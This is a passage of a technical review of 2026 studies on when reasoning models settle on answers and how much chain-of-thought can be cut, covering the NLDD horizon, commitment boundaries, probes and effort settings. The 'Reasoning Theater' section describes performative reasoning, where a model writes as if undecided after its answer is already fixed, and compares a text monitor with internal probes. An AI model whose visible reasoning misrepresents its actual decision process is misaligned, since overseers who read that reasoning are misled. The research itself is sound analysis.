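| Dyck-n | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

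The average position is 82%, which is inside the claimed range of 70–85%, but only three of the nine positions are in that range. The full spread is from 62.5% to 100%. On PrOntoQA, Llama and DeepSeek peak at the last step, so a cut at the horizon would remove nothing. The measurements don't support cutting 15–30% as a general rule, because removing the last 15% of the steps would delete the peak step in four of the nine cases, and removing the last 30% would delete it in seven.

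Ye and colleagues also give inconsistent step counts for GSM8K. Their text puts the horizon at step 5 of 6, about 85% of the way through, but their table of horizons lists eight steps. If six is right, DeepSeek's horizon moves to 83%, inside the range, while Llama's and Gemma's move to the last step. Two of the nine horizons would then be inside the range, and four would have no steps after them.

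Neither number applies to every chain. One of the paper's sample GSM8K problems, about a woman who sells duck eggs, takes two steps of arithmetic. A chain that short has no fifth step, so a horizon of 5 doesn't show where to cut it, and the averages at late positions can only come from longer chains. The positions are also measured in steps, while the pruning claim is about tokens. If the last steps are short restatements, the final quarter of the steps may contain much less than a quarter of the tokens.

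Some of the peaks barely stand out. Any list of averages has a highest value, even if all of them are close to zero. On Dyck-n, Llama's mean NLDD over all positions was 3.0% in the main results and 0.61% in the appendix, where the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19% to 2.06%. On average, altering a step and dropping the rest had little effect on Llama's confidence, so its horizon at step 11 may be noise. Gemma's horizon on Dyck-n is one of the three inside the range, but Gemma's reported accuracy on the task was 0%, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that they used only samples with correct final answers.

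Each position is also measured on few chains. Five versions of 100 chains make at most 500 altered chains per task, or about 31 for each of PrOntoQA's 16 steps. Even with all positions pooled, Llama's mean NLDD on GSM8K is 96.7% with an interval from 69% to 122%. A few chains with tiny clean margins could cause much of that spread. If a chain's clean margin is 0.1 and its altered margin is −0.9, its NLDD is 1,000%, which would raise the average of 31 chains by about 32 points. The researchers exclude a chain only when its clean margin is below one millionth. They give no interval for *k\**.

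The paper also checks the horizon against a second definition, the point where mean NLDD falls most steeply, and reports that the two agree to within one step on every task. For the models that peak at step 16, this is possible only if their scores never fell. The last available comparison is between steps 15 and 16, and the score cannot fall there because step 16 has the maximum. That comparison could count as the "steepest fall" only if the scores rose or stayed level everywhere else too, in which case there is no decline after which to prune.

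### What low and high scores mean for a cut

A score near zero at a late step is good evidence that the ending can be cut. Given only the earlier steps and one false statement, the model was as confident in the right answer as after the full chain, so the earlier steps were evidently enough. Ye and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a low score may mean either that the model relies little on the step or that earlier steps had already settled the answer. The difference matters for explaining the model's reasoning, but not for shortening the chain. The best support for their pruning claim is DeepSeek's result on GSM8K, where NLDD peaks at step 5 and then comes close to zero.

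High scores are harder to use because the false statement may cause some of the lost margin, and a real cut would not leave that statement in the text. The invented figures below show both treatments of the lamp trace, which has a gap of 8 logits when complete.

| Step | False version of the step | Gap after the false step | NLDD | Gap if the trace stops just before this step | Share of the gap lost |
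|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 + 24 = 62 | −2 | 125% | 5 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 70 − 26 = 45, which matches April | 2 | 75% | 7.8 | 2.5% |
| 4 | So the total is 62 | −4 | 150% | 8 | 0% |

Step 4 has the highest NLDD, so the horizon is the end of the trace and the method would cut nothing. But stopping after step 2 would reduce the gap by only 2.5%. A false total just before the answer misleads this model, but omitting the total does no harm because 72 already appears earlier in the trace.

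Something similar may have happened on PrOntoQA. The paper's sample chain for that task ends by stating the conclusion, that Sam is a gorpus and not a wumpus. If the last step usually states the conclusion, replacing it with a false version would be especially damaging, which could explain a peak at step 16. In that case, Llama and DeepSeek might have done well with a shorter chain.

### From a peak to a safe place to cut

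The horizon can also come too early. It is the step where the measured effect is greatest, and the effect may still be large at the next step. Suppose mean NLDD is 100% at step 9, 70% at step 10 and 60% at step 11. The horizon is step 9, but these scores give little reason to think that a chain ending there is complete. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes the horizon as the point where causal influence vanishes, which is nearly the opposite of its definition.

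Ye and colleagues encourage the reading that later steps can be cut when they call *k\** "the minimum chain length for reliable task completion", but they did not test a prefix that ends with a true step *k\**. The closest version they tested has a false step immediately after it, so the score at *k\** + 1 is more informative about this cut than the peak is. The commitment boundary, another proposed marker, does not have this problem because it comes from forced answers to unaltered prefixes.

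The researchers partly address this problem by adding the condition that NLDD in the pruning zone is below 20% of its peak. That would rule out the invented case above, but it still allows real losses. Suppose 100 chains have a peak average NLDD of 100%, making the threshold 20%. At some later step, 85 chains have an NLDD of 0 and the other 15 have an NLDD of 120%. The average is 18%, so the step qualifies for pruning, although the model now gets 15 of the 100 problems wrong. A plain cut might do less damage than a false step, but NLDD can't show whether it would.

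Positive and negative scores can also cancel out. If half the chains lose 80% of their margin and the other half gain 80%, the average is 0. A developer who relies on the average would cut all the chains at the same step. To preserve each answer, the developer would need each chain's own score, and computing that requires the right answer.

On GSM8K, the score also covers only part of the answer, because the researchers use the margin for the first token to avoid generating the full answer. Some models write numbers one digit at a time. For such a model, the first token of 72 is 7, so a cut that changed the answer to 70 might not change the measured margin. The other two tasks don't have this problem because their answers are single tokens.

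Ye and colleagues look for further support for the horizon in the models' internal states. They measure how similar these states are across samples, and whether that pattern of similarities persists when a step is false. They also measure how directly the internal state moves from the start of the chain to its end. Their results do not support the claim, made in their description of the methods, that these measures decline together with NLDD and so validate the horizon. The pattern of similarities stayed stable across the horizon in most comparisons, and in Gemma and DeepSeek the directness of the path hardly changed between the first step and the last. They interpret the stability as a sign that the models keep tracking the problem without using what they track. That may be right, but in that case NLDD is the only support for the horizon.

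Their Dyck-n results show why reading a model's internal states can't replace testing its answers. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, recovered the number of open brackets in Gemma with 82% accuracy, but Gemma's accuracy on the task was 0%. A model can therefore hold the relevant information at some point in the chain and still be unable to turn it into an answer there.

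### Gemma's negative scores

Gemma's mean NLDD on PrOntoQA was −52.5%, so on average its margin for the right answer was about 50% larger after an altered chain than after the clean one. Gemma answered 99% of the questions correctly. The other two models had positive means. The paper's tables list 84.3% for DeepSeek and 20.6% for Llama, but its text swaps the two values.

Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had worked out its answers beforehand and that the chain only interfered. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on activations at the last token before the chain and found that instruction-tuned models often do determine their answer before writing any of it. If Gemma did so here, the whole chain might be unnecessary, and cutting at step 11 of 16 would be far too cautious. Asking Gemma the same questions with no chain would test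 this directly.

The second half of their conclusion, that the later steps interfere, fits the experiment poorly. They report that Gemma's NLDD fell from −22.9% to −120.2% beyond the horizon. These look like averages over steps 1–11 and steps 12–16, because weighting them by the number of steps gives −53.3%, close to the overall mean. An NLDD of −120.2% means altering the chain more than doubled the margin. But altering a chain at step 16 removes none of the later reasoning, while altering it near the beginning removes almost all of it. If the later reasoning were the distraction, removing almost all of it should have helped the most, but it seems to have helped the least.

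The false sentence itself may have raised the margin. PrOntoQA's answers are "True" and "False", and the paper's sample alteration turns "Every" into "No". A negative statement just before the answer might push a model towards "False" regardless of the logic, which would help on every question where "False" is right. Scoring the two kinds of question separately would test this guess. False steps near the beginning may also have done some harm of their own and hidden part of the benefit of a shorter chain. Either way, a negative score doesn't establish that cutting would improve Gemma's answers.

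### How far the result extends

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three tasks, two of them synthetic, and have no results for larger models or open-ended problems. The models always picked the most probable token, and the researchers note that sampling might move the horizon. They also note that they assume a chain comes in explicit steps, so free-form reasoning would have to be divided some other way.

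That assumption matters a great deal for reasoning models. In a prepared chain, step 11 of 12 does much the same job in every problem, so an average over chains has a clear meaning. A reasoning model may reach its result a third of the way through one trace and abandon a wrong approach near the end of another. Averaging the two by position would hide the fact that the end of the first trace is safer to cut than the end of the second. Zhao and colleagues also found low-scoring steps scattered among high-scoring ones in the traces of newer models, which makes a single horizon less plausible for those models.

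The claim has stayed the same since the paper first appeared in February 2026. Ye and colleagues put the horizon at 70–85% both in their abstract in the 2026 listing of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and in the revised paper of June 2026. The revision reports no experiment in which they cut chains at *k\** and measured accuracy. With fairly little compute, they could locate the horizon on one set of problems, stop the chains for a second set at that step while leaving the remaining sentences intact, and compare the forced answers with those after the full chains.

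## When do reasoning models settle on an answer?

Several studies from 2026 follow each trace separately to find the point where the model's answer becomes fixed, because a single horizon for each task can't show when a particular trace has stopped affecting its answer. In these studies, the answer often becomes fixed well before the trace ends. Estimates of how much text comes afterwards range from about a third of the tokens to the entire trace, partly because the studies define settling differently.

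### The largest rise in confidence

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) look for a single sentence at which the model commits to its answer. They split the model's full trace into *n* sentences and, for each *i* from 0 to *n*, force an answer from the first *i* sentences. A program then checks whether each forced answer is equivalent to the one the model gives after the full trace, which need not be correct.

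Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence after *i* sentences, measured by the probability of the first token of its answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest rise:

$$\Delta_i=p_i-p_{i-1},\qquad i^{*}=\arg\max_{1\le i\le n}\Delta_i$$

Here is the calculation for the lamp trace, with invented figures:

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Confidence | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
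| 0 | 60 | 0.20 | |
| 1 | 64 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 72 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 72 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 72 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The boundary is at the second sentence. Scalena and colleagues also set a threshold halfway between the first and last confidence values, which is 0.595 here. They treat the model as having no guess when confidence is below this threshold. When confidence is above it, the model has either its final answer or a "mid-guess", a confident answer that later changes.

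The experiments tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on four benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2025, ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). Confidence usually jumped instead of climbing gradually. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma, leaving a tail of 77–87%, and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, leaving 32–57%.

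A large share of a short trace may still not be many tokens. On MATH-500, the gpt-oss-20b traces that went straight to the final answer averaged about 306 tokens, so a 57% tail would be only about 174 tokens. Traces with at least one mid-guess averaged 688.

The definition of *i\** does not require the answer to stay the same afterwards. Scalena and colleagues checked this separately and found that confidence stayed above the halfway threshold after the boundary in every trace, and that nearly all the later forced answers matched the final one.

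They define $p_i$ in two ways, which makes the confidence check harder to interpret. In the main text it is the highest probability the model gives to any first token, while in an appendix it is the probability of the first token of the final answer. Suppose a model's confidence starts at 0.10, rises to 0.80 for the answer 62, drops to 0.45 when it detects a mistake, and ends at 0.99 for the answer 72. Under the main-text definition, the largest rise is the one to 62, the wrong answer. This evidently didn't happen in the gpt-oss-20b traces they kept from AIME 2025, because forcing an answer at *i\** always gave the same answer as the full trace.

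Mid-guesses are a reason not to treat confidence alone as a sign that the model has settled. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, they had an average probability of 0.69. They also tended to recur when the model solved the same problem again. The median overlap between the sets of mid-guesses in two traces was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. The model therefore seems to reach some wrong answers regularly before it reaches the right one.

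The boundary can't be identified from the wording of the trace. About 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but", at similar rates before and after the boundary. It also can't be confirmed until the trace is complete, since a larger rise could always come later. Scalena and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations to look for it during generation. The reported savings are up to 55% of the reasoning tokens in the paper's abstract and up to 35% in its conclusion.

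### Problems missing from the sample

Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning. From the rest, they kept only traces that, in full, raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Confidence therefore rises in every trace they kept, but the rise may be spread over several sentences.

These exclusions make sense for studying what reasoning contributes, but they affect any estimate of how much text a system could save. If a model can answer the lamp question immediately, its whole trace is a removable tail, but the average leaves that trace out. Ordinary use includes many such questions, so the average tail could be longer in practice. The second condition also leaves mainly traces that end in the right answer. The measurements therefore provide little evidence about when a model settles on a wrong answer, although a cut that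 preserves the original answer has to work for those traces too.

With a third filter, Scalena and colleagues discarded traces in which different answers began with the same token, such as 49 and 420, an ambiguity that also affects NLDD. The filter removed about 9% of traces on average, but it removed 57% for Gemma on AIME 2025, which would leave 39 of 90. So Gemma's early boundary is much less certain on that benchmark than on the others.

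### Reading the answer before the model states it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare forced answers with two other ways of predicting a model's final answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge from which they removed questions with known errors. Each method had to predict which of four options the model would choose, using only part of the trace.

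The first method was a probe trained on the model's activations. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, a probe that read the activations at a single token averaged 32% accuracy, not far above chance, while one that pooled information from the whole prefix averaged 88%. The same kind of probe trained on random labels stayed near chance, which suggests that the pooled probe was decoding an answer already present in the activations rather than computing the answer itself.

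They compared the probabilities of the four letters for forced answers. For the text monitor, they gave the prefix to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it which letter the first model would choose. They let the monitor answer that there wasn't enough evidence, and instructed it not to solve the question or guess early. The monitor therefore roughly measures when the trace reveals an answer to a cautious reader.

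On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate near the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were undecided when its answer is already available internally. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved as the trace went on.

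They summarize the contrast by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace. A difference near 0 means that the two rise at about the same rate, though the probe can still be much more accurate than the monitor. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

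By this standard, 41% of DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux (215 of 522) were settled from the first step, meaning the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. The share for GPT-OSS was 24%. In one DeepSeek-R1 trace, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

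In another trace, the question asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. After going through each option, DeepSeek-R1 settled on the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in it reached 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions and changed its answer. A rule that stopped the reasoning as soon as confidence reached 90% would have missed the correction.

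The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* says that stopping when the probe is confident could save up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. But in the body of the paper, the savings for DeepSeek-R1 are 68% on MMLU-Redux with a confidence threshold of 95%, and 50% on GPQA-Diamond with a threshold of 80%. In both cases the model keeps 97% of its original accuracy, so an original score of 80% would fall to 77.6%.

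These savings come from replacing the model's answer with the probe's. Boppana and colleagues stop the trace and use the letter the probe favors, so the experiment doesn't directly show what DeepSeek-R1 would have answered after the cut, although the probe's confidence closely tracked the accuracy of forced answers. The probe can only choose among four letters, so for tasks that require an arbitrary number or a proof, the model would have to generate the answer itself after the cut.

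### Nine models and the correct answer's probability

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a measure that needs no trained probe. At the end of each reasoning step, they passed the model's internal state through the part of the network that normally turns the final state into token probabilities. This technique, the logit lens, gives a rough view of the prediction forming inside the model. They counted the model as committed when the probability of the correct answer's token exceeded 0.3.

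They then compare this reading with the text. For a trace of *T* steps, let $c_t$ be 1 if the model counts as committed at step *t*, and let $w_t$ be 1 if the correct answer has appeared in the trace by then. The share of steps where the two agree is

$$\mathrm{BCA}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[c_t=w_t]$$

BCA stands for Belief-CoT Agreement. In the lamp trace, suppose the probability of 72 is 0.4 after step 1 and 0.9 after each later step. The trace doesn't contain 72 until step 2, so the two measures disagree once in four steps and BCA is 75%.

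BCA averaged 61.9% across nine models and seven benchmarks. Three of the models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and three were Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes, included for comparison. A step also counts as a disagreement if the answer is in the text but the internal probability is low, so a low BCA does not necessarily mean that a model committed early. But Li and colleagues found that lower agreement tended to go with earlier commitment relative to the text (correlation −0.48).

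The threshold is lenient for some tasks. On PrOntoQA, a model that gave "True" and "False" a probability of 0.5 each would count as committed to the right one. Li and colleagues report that their results are stable for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, but even the highest requires little more than even odds. The measure also depends on the correct answer, so it doesn't detect commitment to a wrong one.

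ProsQA, a planning task in which the model must find a path through a graph, had the lowest agreement, at 27% averaged over the nine models. In an example from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, the model counted as committed by the first step. Yet models almost never solved ProsQA problems without a chain of thought and solved more than 94% with one, so an early reading on this task can't mean that the rest of the chain is unnecessary. It may reflect a weak preference that the model can't yet turn into an answer, much as Gemma's internal bracket count did not lead to correct answers in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

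The study's best-known figure is that 58.0% of the 168,302 detected mismatches were "confabulated steps", where the model kept writing but the internal probability hardly changed. Mismatches can overlap, and the figure doesn't directly measure the share of a trace's tokens that could be removed.

### What the paired cuts compare

Li and colleagues also cut traces and forced answers. They took 2,088 traces from eight models in which only the detector for confabulated steps had fired. They cut each trace at the confabulated step with the highest probability for the correct answer, and separately at a step chosen at random. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher with the highest-probability cut than with the random one.

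They take this as evidence that text after such steps contributes little to the answer, but the comparison supports a weaker conclusion. A random cut often comes too early, while the chosen cut comes where the model looks most ready to give the right answer. The chosen cut would probably do better even if the remaining text still improved some answers. Comparing the answer forced at the chosen cut with the answer after the full trace would test whether the remaining text was unnecessary.

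A second comparison used a cut only one or two steps away. The average advantage then fell to 2.8 points. An appendix breaks this smaller advantage down by task:

| Benchmark | Traces | Accuracy compared with a neighboring cut |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 39 | +10.3 points |
| Logical deduction | 400 | +8.0 points |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 325 | +7.7 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 400 | +4.5 points |
| MATH-500 | 363 | −0.3 points |
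| GPQA-Diamond | 161 | −0.6 points |
| PrOntoQA | 400 | −4.5 points |

The first four differences are statistically significant at the 5% level and the last three are not. The effect disappears on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond and reverses on PrOntoQA. Li and colleagues suggest that on calculation-heavy tasks the model is still computing its answer when the detector fires, so the cut removes useful work.

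That may be right, but a difference near 0 could have other causes. If the model had settled on its answer several steps earlier, two neighboring cuts would score the same because both would preserve that answer. They would also score the same if both came too early. The results for mathematics and science therefore show that the detector's cuts are no better than cuts a step or two earlier or later, but they don't show whether those tails are safe to remove.

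The advantage over a neighboring cut was 5.6 points for models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, but it was not clearly different from zero for smaller models or for 32-billion-parameter models.

### Why the tail lengths differ

A trace can have several tails, depending on what counts as settling. Suppose the four steps of the lamp trace take 18, 10, 14 and 8 tokens:

| What counts as settling | Earliest point | Tokens left | Share of the trace |
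|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read 72 from the activations | Before step 1 | 50 | 100% |
| The model answers 72 if forced to stop | After step 1 | 32 | 64% |
| The trace states 72 | After step 2 | 22 | 44% |

The activations may contain the answer before the model can give it when asked, and a model forced to stop can do the remaining addition while answering. Cutting only after the model states an answer would usually remove less text.

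This order can change. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillations, Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace while the probe improved. They suggest that a model stopped mid-calculation may answer from that calculation instead of giving the answer it would eventually reach. A tail measured with the probe would then include points where cutting the trace produces a wrong answer. The forced-answer measure is therefore the relevant one when the truncated model has to give the answer.

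A forced answer may also be a confident guess that further reasoning would change. The convergence point of Bogdan and colleagues avoids this problem but requires many resampled runs.

The settling point also depends on whether one records when the model first reaches its final answer or when it last changes its answer. A model might reach 72, switch to 70 after a faulty check, and later return to 72. Cutting at the first 72 would keep the final answer, but cutting while the model is on 70 wouldn't. The text after the first 72 is therefore longer than the stretch in which a cut at any point would keep the answer.

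*Stop When Reasoning Converges* gives a simpler estimate for five reasoning models, with 41–52% of the tokens coming after the model had reached its final answer. The main figures are below, though some are token savings rather than measurements of how much text came after the final answer.

| Measure | Models and tasks | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After the largest rise in confidence | Gemma 4, four benchmarks | 77–87% |
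| After the largest rise in confidence | gpt-oss-20b, four benchmarks | 32–57% |
| After reaching the final answer | Five reasoning models | 41–52% |
| Saved by stopping on a probe's confidence | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 68% |
| Saved by stopping on a probe's confidence | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 50% |

Averaging these percentages would make little sense because the probe savings come with some loss of accuracy and depend on a chosen threshold, while the commitment boundaries come from filtered traces that an observer examined in full. None of the percentages measures how much of a new trace could safely be removed.

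All of these definitions work less well on problems with several correct answers. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave models puzzles that assign five values to five entities and have two, four or six valid solutions. On the puzzles with six, each model's favorite solution made up 58–72% of its valid answers, compared with about 26% if it had chosen evenly. If the favorite's share were 65%, valid answers from two full runs would differ at least 45% of the time, so a forced answer that differs from one full run might be another acceptable solution. Under a measure that tracks the probability of one correct answer, that solution would count as a failure to commit.

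Models may also not settle on the whole answer to such a puzzle at once. On new problems, the models' answers matched a search that first fills in the entity with the fewest remaining options more often than they matched one that takes the entities in order of name. Hou and Tang caution that the search describes the outputs, not the computation behind them. If a trace does proceed this way, the answer is settled piece by piece, and a boundary based on its first token could come long before the last entity has a value.

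### Task difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues argue that performative reasoning depends on difficulty, because models settle on an answer early for recall questions and later for hard science questions. Scalena and colleagues argue that model family has a stronger effect than difficulty. Gemma's boundary comes no later than 23% of the tokens, while gpt-oss-20b's comes no earlier than 43%.

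Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of problems. The clearest performative traces in *Reasoning Theater* are those where the answer was available from the start. Scalena and colleagues' first filter removes the problems that a model can solve without reasoning, and none of their benchmarks consists mainly of recall questions. With most of the easy cases gone, difficulty can affect the result less, and differences in how models write after reaching an answer are easier to see.

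Each study also contains some evidence for the other's conclusion. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probe was confident from start to finish in 41% of DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 24% of GPT-OSS's, so the model made a difference there too. And gpt-oss-20b's boundary varied by 25 percentage points, so the task may also have a sizeable effect. Scalena and colleagues themselves observe that models may spend a larger share of their reasoning choosing among candidate answers when tasks are more complex.

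Li and colleagues found larger differences between benchmarks than between models. Average agreement ranged from 27% to 78% across benchmarks and from 50% to 73% across models, and they found no significant effect of the model in a test on four models. But models differed sharply on MMLU-Pro, where agreement was about 90% for four models and between 13% and 25% for the other five. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it was 90% at 7 billion parameters, 19% at 14 billion and 90% at 32 billion. Neither difficulty nor model family explains this pattern well, and it may partly reflect how the method extracts answers from different models.

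Difficulty also depends on the model, since one model can simply recall an answer that another has to work out. When Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek models of different sizes on the same MMLU-Redux questions, a probe could read the full 671-billion-parameter model's answer almost immediately. The probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the chain of thought.

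The share of text after the boundary depends on how much reasoning the model needs to reach an answer and how much it writes afterwards. A harder problem may increase both. If a model reaches its answer after 150 tokens and stops at 300, and on a harder problem reaches it after 3,000 and stops at 6,000, the boundary is at 50% both times, even though the model needed twenty times as many tokens to reach the second answer. A fair comparison would give the same unfiltered problems to several models and report the number of tokens before and after the boundary.

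## How does a causal rule differ from a length limit?

A length limit ends the reasoning after a set number of tokens or a set share of the trace. A causal rule ends it once the remaining text would no longer change the answer. Two traces of the same length can reach that point at very different places, so a length limit cuts some traces too early and others too late. But the point can't be observed directly while the model is still writing, so a causal rule that saves output tokens has to predict what a truncation test would show, and it can be wrong.

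### Caps, budgets and effort settings

The simplest length limit is a cap on tokens. OpenAI's `max_output_tokens`, for example, caps the combined total of the reasoning, the visible answer and some hidden formatting. A run can hit the cap before the answer begins, so OpenAI advises developers new to reasoning models to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. A cap that high guards against runaway costs but does little to shorten ordinary reasoning.

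Budget forcing makes a tighter cap usable, because the user still gets a reply based on whatever reasoning fit within the budget. But it requires control over the model's text, which users of closed services don't have.

Those users mostly get an effort setting instead. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", although few models support all of them. At any level, the models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance" on how readily and deeply Claude reasons. At the low level Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, at the default level (high) it almost always reasons, and at the top level nothing limits how deeply it reasons. Anthropic warns that steering Claude to think less often may reduce quality on tasks that benefit from reasoning, and tells developers to measure the effect on their own requests. Changing the level partway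 through a conversation also invalidates the prompt cache, so a switch meant to save reasoning tokens can raise the cost of rereading earlier text.

Numeric budgets for reasoning are disappearing from Anthropic's models. Anthropic recommended an effort level instead of a token budget for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and now calls the manual budget "legacy" in its documentation. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to running Claude on Amazon's cloud, says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 return an error if a request includes a manual budget. Vercel's gateway, which passes requests to many companies' models, still accepts a thinking budget if the model supports it, but not together with an effort level.

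A lower effort setting can affect the reasoning from the first token and doesn't truncate it, so a low-effort trace is not the beginning of the high-effort trace the model would otherwise have written. The developer chooses the level without knowing when the model will settle on an answer, and the setting doesn't put a firm limit on the trace's length.

### Why "drop the last 20%" needs a finished trace

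A rule that removes a fixed fraction of each trace can't be applied during generation, as a cap can, because it depends on the trace's final length, which isn't known yet. Suppose the rule removes the last 20% and a model has written 800 tokens. The model should stop now if the full trace would be 1,000 tokens long, but write another 3,200 if it would be 5,000.

A developer could use the average length of earlier traces in place of the current trace's final length, but this turns the fraction into a fixed cap. If the average is 3,000 tokens, keeping 80% means a cap of 2,400. A trace that would have ended at 1,000 tokens is not cut, while one that would have run to 5,000 loses 52% of its length. Ye and colleagues' suggestion that the last 15–30% of a chain can be cut has the same problem, however good the evidence for the percentage might be.

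Fixed fractions do work on finished traces, for instance when a developer shortens them for use as training data.

### Ten chains that settle at different points

In a hypothetical example, ten chains are each 1,000 tokens long. A chain settles at the earliest token after which every forced answer matches the full chain's answer. The ten chains settle at 200, 300, 400, 450, 500, 550, 600, 700, 850 and 950 tokens.

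| Where the chains stop | Tokens written | Saved | Chains cut too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 950 | 9,500 | 5% | 0 |
| All at 800 | 8,000 | 20% | 2 |
| All at 550 | 5,500 | 45% | 4 |
| Each at its own settling point | 5,500 | 45% | 0 |
| Each 100 tokens after its settling point, or at its end | 6,450 | 35.5% | 0 |

A cut at 800 tokens is too early for the chains that settle at 850 and 950, and it leaves the first chain running for 600 tokens after it has settled. Moving the cut can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A common limit that never cuts a chain too early has to be set at 950, which saves just 5% of the tokens.

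If we knew each chain's settling point, stopping there would save 45% of the tokens without cutting any chain too early. A single cut for all chains that saves the same 45% comes too early for four of them. The detector in the last row, which always fires 100 tokens late, is a more realistic target and would still save nearly twice as much as the cut at 800. If a detector stopped two of the ten chains too soon, it would be no safer than the cut at 800, even if it saved more.

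The count in the last column is an upper limit on the number of answers that change, because a chain may already have its final answer at the cut and only later switch away from it and back.

Stopping each chain separately helps because chains settle at different points. In real traces these points vary a good deal, even within one benchmark. If all ten chains settled at 550, a single cut at 550 would save 45% without any detector.

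### Fixed cuts on real traces

Han and colleagues tested fixed-fraction cuts on MATH-500 before designing their training method. They took full traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each, and forced the model to answer. Over 90% of the originally correct answers stayed correct with 75% of the trace, about three-quarters with 50%, and nearly half with 25%.

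The paper concludes that models gather most of the crucial information early and that later steps contribute little to correctness. That fits the problems whose answers survived the cut at 25%. But the average also includes problems that needed the later steps, since about a quarter of the solved problems went wrong when the second half of the trace was missing.

These figures also show roughly where the traces settle. If an answer stays correct once the model has reached it, about 50% of the correctly solved problems settle in the first quarter of the trace, 25% in the second, 15% in the third, and up to 10% in the last. The average settling point would then be between 21% and 46% of the way through. If the traces were equally long, stopping each one at the point where it settles would save between 54% and 79% of the tokens without losing any correct answers. The fixed cut at 75% saves 25%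 of the tokens and loses up to 10% of the correct answers. The real difference in savings is probably smaller, because harder problems tend to have longer traces and may settle later.

Han and colleagues describe the cut at 75% as having "almost no accuracy loss". Some wrong answers became right after truncation, which would offset part of the damage, but there were few wrong answers to correct. In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured 89% accuracy for the same model on the same benchmark, or about 445 problems solved and 55 missed. If a cut kept 92% of the correct answers, the model would lose about 36 of them and would have to correct roughly two-thirds of its wrong answers to make up the loss.

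### Probe exits against fixed cuts

Scalena and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule on the same traces. They trained a probe to classify each sentence by whether the model had no confident answer, a temporary one or its final one. The training labels came from forced answers, so the probe learned to predict the outcome of a truncation test. The probe-based rule stopped a trace after *k* consecutive sentences classed as "final" and then forced an answer. The fixed cuts kept the first 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of each trace.

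The main results are for gpt-oss-20b. On held-out MATH-500 traces, accuracy was 80% with full traces and fell as low as 57% with fixed cuts. With *k* = 1, the probe saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full-trace accuracy, for an accuracy of about 71%. With *k* = 5, it saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the full-trace accuracy, for an accuracy of about 78%. Waiting for more agreement uses more tokens because the model keeps writing until the probe gives the same result again.

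Scalena and colleagues report that the probe did better than fixed cuts at every setting they tried. The fixed cuts had an advantage because they used the full length of each trace, which isn't known during generation, while the probe used only the text so far. The comparison did not include a plain token cap, which is the length rule a live system could apply, or established early-exit methods.

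The probe was trained only on mathematics problems from MATH-500, and its results on other benchmarks were mixed. It saved 25% of the tokens on AIME 2025 and 35% on GPQA-Diamond. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, it saved only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, a larger drop than on the other two. Fixed cuts lost even more accuracy on all three benchmarks, but the probe's small saving on ZebraLogic did not justify the loss of accuracy.

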